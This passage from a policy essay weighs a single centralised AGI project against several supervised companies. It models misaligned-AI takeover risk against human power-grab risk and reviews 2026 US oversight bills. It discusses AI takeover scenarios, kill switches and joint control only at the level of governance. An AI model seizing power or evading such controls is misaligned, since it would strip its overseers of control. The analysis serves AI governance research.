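Giving outsiders more control often makes theft easier, as it does when Davidson's companies receive their own copies of the weights. Joint control avoids much of this risk. If nine countries each held part of a secret that any six parts could reconstruct, and each had an independent 20% chance of losing its part, a thief would have only about a 0.3% chance of collecting enough parts. Requiring several parties to approve before a chip starts training would work similarly, because corrupting one of them would not give anyone control.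 However, the parties could deadlock, which would be dangerous if the project needed to act quickly against somebody else's AI.

Joint control also requires parties that are independent in practice. Six governments that depend on the United States for their defence might all hand over their parts of the key if an American president asked. Including one or two countries that could safely refuse would help more than adding several that couldn't, even if it made the negotiations harder.

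The members would have to install these checks before they were needed. They could refuse to deliver the project's first chips until every kill switch worked, and could repeat the test before each new training run. If a government objected to a test lasting a few minutes, that would warn the others while they still had chips to withhold.

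## Weighing the dangers against the benefits

Even a well-designed project would carry some danger that its leaders would escape the checks on them. Whether to create one depends on how that danger compares with the disasters the project might prevent.

Merging the developers would change the chances of three disasters. Less racing might make a misaligned takeover less likely. Better security might do the same for dangerous spread, in which criminals or hostile governments get AI that helps them kill people on a vast scale. A power grab would probably become more likely. If each disaster has a badness that we can write as a number, centralising is better when

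(fall in takeover risk × badness of takeover) + (fall in spread risk × badness of spread) > (rise in power-grab risk × badness of power grab)

The first term, the fall in the chance of a misaligned takeover, can be negative. If a merger made China race harder and so raised that chance, the term would count against the merger.

### Two worked cases

If we leave out dangerous spread for now and set the badness of a misaligned takeover at 1, centralising is better when the badness of a power grab is less than the fall in takeover risk divided by the rise in power-grab risk. The percentages here are invented.

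| | Takeover risk: several projects → one | Power-grab risk: several projects → one | Centralising is better if a power grab is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is fairly easy | 20% → 15% | 5% → 15% | less than half as bad as a takeover |
| Alignment is hard | 60% → 40% | 5% → 15% | less than twice as bad as a takeover |

Someone who thinks tyranny and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are equally bad should reject the merger if alignment is easy and accept it if alignment is hard, even though the merger adds the same danger of tyranny in both cases. Much of the disagreement about centralisation is therefore about how hard alignment is.

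Dangerous spread changes these thresholds only a little unless it could be nearly as bad as a takeover. Suppose a merger cuts the chance of dangerous spread from 8% to 4%. If dangerous spread is a quarter as bad as a takeover, the thresholds rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 2 to 2.1. If it is equally bad, they rise to 0.9 and 2.4.

The table also treats the two main risks as separate, but people can use AI to seize power only if the AI obeys them. In the easy case, AI stays under human control 80% of the time with several projects, and a power grab follows in 5 of those 80 cases, or about 6%. With one project, it follows in 15 of 85, or about 18%. If the same rates held in the hard case, the power-grab risk would be 2.5% with several projects and 10.6% with one. The merger would then add about 8 percentage points of power-grab risk rather than 10, and the threshold would rise to about 2.5. Hard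 alignment thus favours centralisation both because there is more takeover risk to remove and because people are less likely to have an obedient AI to misuse.

### Whether a human takeover would be worse

In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson questions the common assumption that a human dictator would be better than a misaligned AI because he would at least be human.

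He expects a human-level AI to meet human moral standards better, on average, than a randomly chosen person. Current models are already more patient and honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors, and people still gain from behaving badly. Developers, however, can choose what to reward in training and can monitor an AI far more closely than anyone can monitor a child. A human who seized the world would also probably be more ruthless than a randomly chosen person, because ruthless people are more likely to try.

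A strong reply is that the AI would not be typical either. Developers train AI not to seize power, so if an AI did so, its training would have failed in an important way. The good behaviour of ordinary models would then be poor evidence of this one's goals. A ruthless dictator's values are at least familiar. He probably enjoys company, admires some art or loves his children, and might let most people live tolerable lives. An AI might value something that nobody would recognise as worthwhile, and might kill everyone because they were in the way.

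But a human ruler is more likely than an indifferent AI to want people to suffer, whether as punishment or for pleasure. With advanced technology, he might also live indefinitely, so his subjects could not count on his death to end his rule, as people under past tyrants could.

A small chance of deliberate cruelty can determine whether a human takeover is worse than a takeover by misaligned AI. Suppose the AI takeover destroys everything of value, a loss of 1. The human takeover has a 90% chance of destroying half of it and a 10% chance of creating a world three times as bad as extinction, a loss of 3. The expected loss from the human takeover is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75, so it is less bad than the AI takeover. If the cruel world is ten times as bad as extinction, the expected loss is 1.45 and the human takeover is worse.

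Both figures lead to the same conclusions in the two worked cases. They are above 0.5, so centralising is worse in the easy case, and below 2, so it is better in the hard one. Davidson's question matters most when a merger would cut takeover risk by about as much as it would raise power-grab risk.

### Where the main authors disagree

Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. Even a merger that eliminated takeover risk could therefore reduce it by at most 10 percentage points. They expect a much smaller reduction because they think China would respond by speeding up. Their conclusion against centralising follows fairly easily from these assumptions, though they say in their note for Forethought that they have not modelled the trade-off between the risks.

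Most of the ways they say they could be wrong would change one term in the condition. If only a single project could be secure, a merger would reduce spread risk by more. If regulation failed to restrain rival companies, or China could not keep up, a merger would reduce takeover risk by more. If someone found a reliable way to make a single project share its AI and resist coups, a merger would increase power-grab risk by less.

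Two of their other doubts are about which options are available. The first is that centralisation might be inevitable, which would leave only its form to decide. They are not convinced that it is, since governments can also work with several companies through contracts and partnerships. The second is that the only single project available might be a very good one, or the only companies available might be badly regulated. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters much more than the number of projects.

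A competent government would probably do well at either running a single project or regulating several companies, and an incompetent one would probably do badly at both. Advocates on each side often compare their own arrangement under a good government with the other under a bad one. Suppose the total risk of disaster is 15% with a well-run single project, 45% with a badly run one, 12% with well-regulated companies and 30% with badly regulated ones. Comparing 15% with 30% would make it seem that centralising halves the risk, but under either government the risk is lower with several companies.

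Leopold Aschenbrenner reached the opposite conclusion from Hadshar and Davidson, even though he was optimistic about solving alignment. In *Situational Awareness*, he argued that a startup should not control superintelligence and could not protect it from Chinese spies. He thought a government project could protect it, and might gain a large enough lead to devote part of it to safety at the most dangerous stage. He also trusted American courts, elections and military command more than he trusted company executives.

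To reflect his case, the condition must also include the chance that an authoritarian government gains world dominance first. If a merger cut that chance from 20% to 10%, and such a world were 80% as bad as a misaligned takeover, the benefit would equal an 8-percentage-point cut in takeover risk. Added to the 5 points in the easy case, it would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 1.3. Centralising would then be the better choice even if alignment were fairly easy, provided a power grab was no worse than a takeover. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would help the United States much in finishing first, which would remove most of this benefit. Aschenbrenner's confidence in American institutions also looks less well founded after the Pentagon tried to punish a company for refusing its terms, although a court blocked part of the punishment.

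### A halt as a third option

MIRI's 2017 strategy relied on one good project with a large lead, but MIRI now opposes any such project. In January 2024 it announced that it had become very pessimistic about solving alignment in time and would work towards an international halt instead. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. They would require international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024.

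The weighing condition helps explain this change. Suppose alignment is so hard that takeover risk is 95% with several projects and 93% with one. At the power-grab rates worked out above, merging the projects adds only about 1 percentage point of power-grab risk, so centralising still meets the condition unless a power grab is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a takeover. But the risk of takeover is still 93% with a single project, so a person with these beliefs has much more reason to want all the projects stopped than to care how many there are.

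A halt could also fail. Governments might cheat, or the agreement might collapse and leave everyone racing to catch up. If a power grab is counted as equally bad as a takeover, the total risk in the hard case is 65% with several projects and 55% with one. Suppose a halt that holds cuts the total to 10%, while one that collapses raises it to 75%. The halt is then better than a single project if it has more than about a 31% chance of holding, and it could lower the risk by up to 45 percentage points. In the easy case, the total risk with several projects is only 25%. If a halt that collapsed raised this to 35%, the halt would need more than a 40% chance of holding to be better than several projects, and it would lower the risk by at most 15 percentage points. These figures exclude people who would die during the halt from diseases that AGI might have cured.

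Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He thinks that AI has great benefits, that it can be built safely, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. In the same article, Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent American ban on superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. An American ban alone would stop the developers closest to building superintelligence but leave China free to continue, and MIRI's proposal depends on stopping both countries.

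A body enforcing an international halt would hold considerable power, since it would have to inspect data centres around the world. But it could not use an AGI of its own to overrule the governments that created it. If it made mistakes or took bribes, that would not put a superintelligence in anyone's hands. If a halt is feasible, it would therefore address the concern about alignment with much less danger of a power grab than a worldwide monopoly on building AGI.

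### Legitimacy as a weight or a constraint

The condition so far leaves out whether the project would have the right to act. One way to include legitimacy is to count its absence as a further harm. In the hard case, with both disasters equally bad, centralising cuts takeover risk by 20 percentage points and raises power-grab risk by 10, a net benefit of 10 points. An unauthorised project would still be worthwhile if its lack of authority were less bad than a 10-point increase in the risk of either disaster. Nobody has a good way to decide how much weight to give that harm, but people already make similar judgements when they decide to break a promise to save a life.

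Legitimacy could also act as a constraint. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, rather than being one more thing to maximise. A surgeon, for example, may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. On this view, if founders have no right to settle humanity's future, they don't gain that right because the expected benefits outweigh the dangers.

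This constraint would rule out a secret private project that planned to control everyone else's use of AGI, but not a single project that a legislature had openly authorised and had real powers to stop. It would not clearly favour the existing companies either. If each of them imposes a serious risk of death on billions of people who have not agreed to it, the constraint may forbid them to continue without permission. It supports public control over AGI, and perhaps a halt, more clearly than it supports having several developers.

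Many philosophers who accept such constraints think they can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. A project's founders could then claim an emergency again, but they would still be judging their own claim. It is more workable to treat legitimacy as a constraint on who makes the decision and to let those people weigh the risks. Legislators could then use the condition above to decide whether to create a single project, but the founders could not use it to justify proceeding without the legislators' approval.

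### Several developers under supervision

In December 2026, the practical alternative to a single project is several American companies under growing but mostly voluntary supervision. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, has no penalties and does not require them to publish audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government does not appoint the auditors and that the accord sets no common testing method.

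The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that President Trump created on 4 October to coordinate AI policy, has set deadlines for the AI Responsibility Accord, including 31 December for hiring auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. CNA reports that the companies are also to announce by that date how they will keep their models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. They have committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation, or by about 1 February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

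Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to check the auditors' findings and take enforcement action. He opposes a broad slowdown because other countries would keep going, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee testing and would let the government block dangerous models.

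| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test models | Most distinctive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee since July; one sponsor is revising it | Independent organisations | Suspending development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | New in the Senate | Independent organisations | Licensing, with approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Limiting how fast capabilities grow |

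Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Trahan has since revised it to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements in several areas, whereas her outline of 19 November would keep stricter state laws. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that she had not published the text by 26 November. Hashim and colleagues call the act the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

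Senator Adam Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say the act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration's approach is officially voluntary. An order Trump signed in June lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes.

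Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three. Evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could limit the growth of capabilities or the resources used to develop frontier models. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. Its sponsors are two Democrats and one Republican.

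None of these proposals is law, and any that this Congress doesn't pass before it ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto it. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

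### What supervision could replace

Common rules could prevent much of the racing among American companies that a merger would prevent. Schiff cites competition between developers as a reason for federal oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A limit on capability growth would apply to all the companies, so none would fall behind the others by obeying. This works only if the regulator can detect secret progress inside a company. Embedded evaluators would be better placed to detect it than auditors hired by the company who report to its board.

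A regulator with power to block releases could also reduce the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, five projects each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, so there was a 23% chance that at least one would release it. Suppose a regulator then checks every system and independently misses the danger one time in five. Each project's chance of a dangerous release falls to 1%, and the chance of at least one among the five falls to about 4.9%, almost the same as the 5% risk from a single unregulated project. A single project with the same regulator would have a 1% risk, but only if its regulator was as independent as one that dealt with five companies.

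Rules that cover only products on sale would miss an important part of the danger. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, but Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Company leaders planning a coup would also be using a model that nobody outside the company had seen. For both dangers, the SAFE AI Act's checks on internal use would matter more than its checks on release.

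The government could also require better security without a merger, and this may be the easiest requirement to get through Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing American model weights. He argues that since nobody in Congress likes this, a law could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models.

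Supervising the companies could not pool their chips to widen the American lead over China. It would also leave their safety research divided among organisations with trade secrets to protect, unless the law made them share it. A regulator can forbid a dangerous project much more easily than it can make people do good work on a safe one, and it could not move hundreds of researchers from making AI more capable to making it safer, as a single manager could.

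The regulator could itself become a source of concentrated power. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, warn against creating an apparatus that officials could misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. A government that could refuse a licence might refuse it to a company that had criticised the president. This is a real danger of licensing, but the power to block a model is less dangerous than the power to command one, because an official who wrongly keeps a model off the market does not gain control of a large number of obedient AI systems.

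Timing may be the worst weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027. Hashim and Irwin report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. But merging several companies into a new government project could easily take as long, so the delay is a stronger argument for acting soon than for choosing a merger.

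Good supervision would also weaken the case for centralising. In the hard case, suppose it cut AI takeover risk from 60% to 50% while the companies stayed separate. A merger that cut the risk to 40% would then save only another 10 percentage points, while still raising power-grab risk by 10 points. The threshold would fall from 2 to 1, so centralising would be worthwhile only if an AI takeover were worse than a human one. If the accord and its auditors achieved almost nothing, the threshold would stay close to 2.
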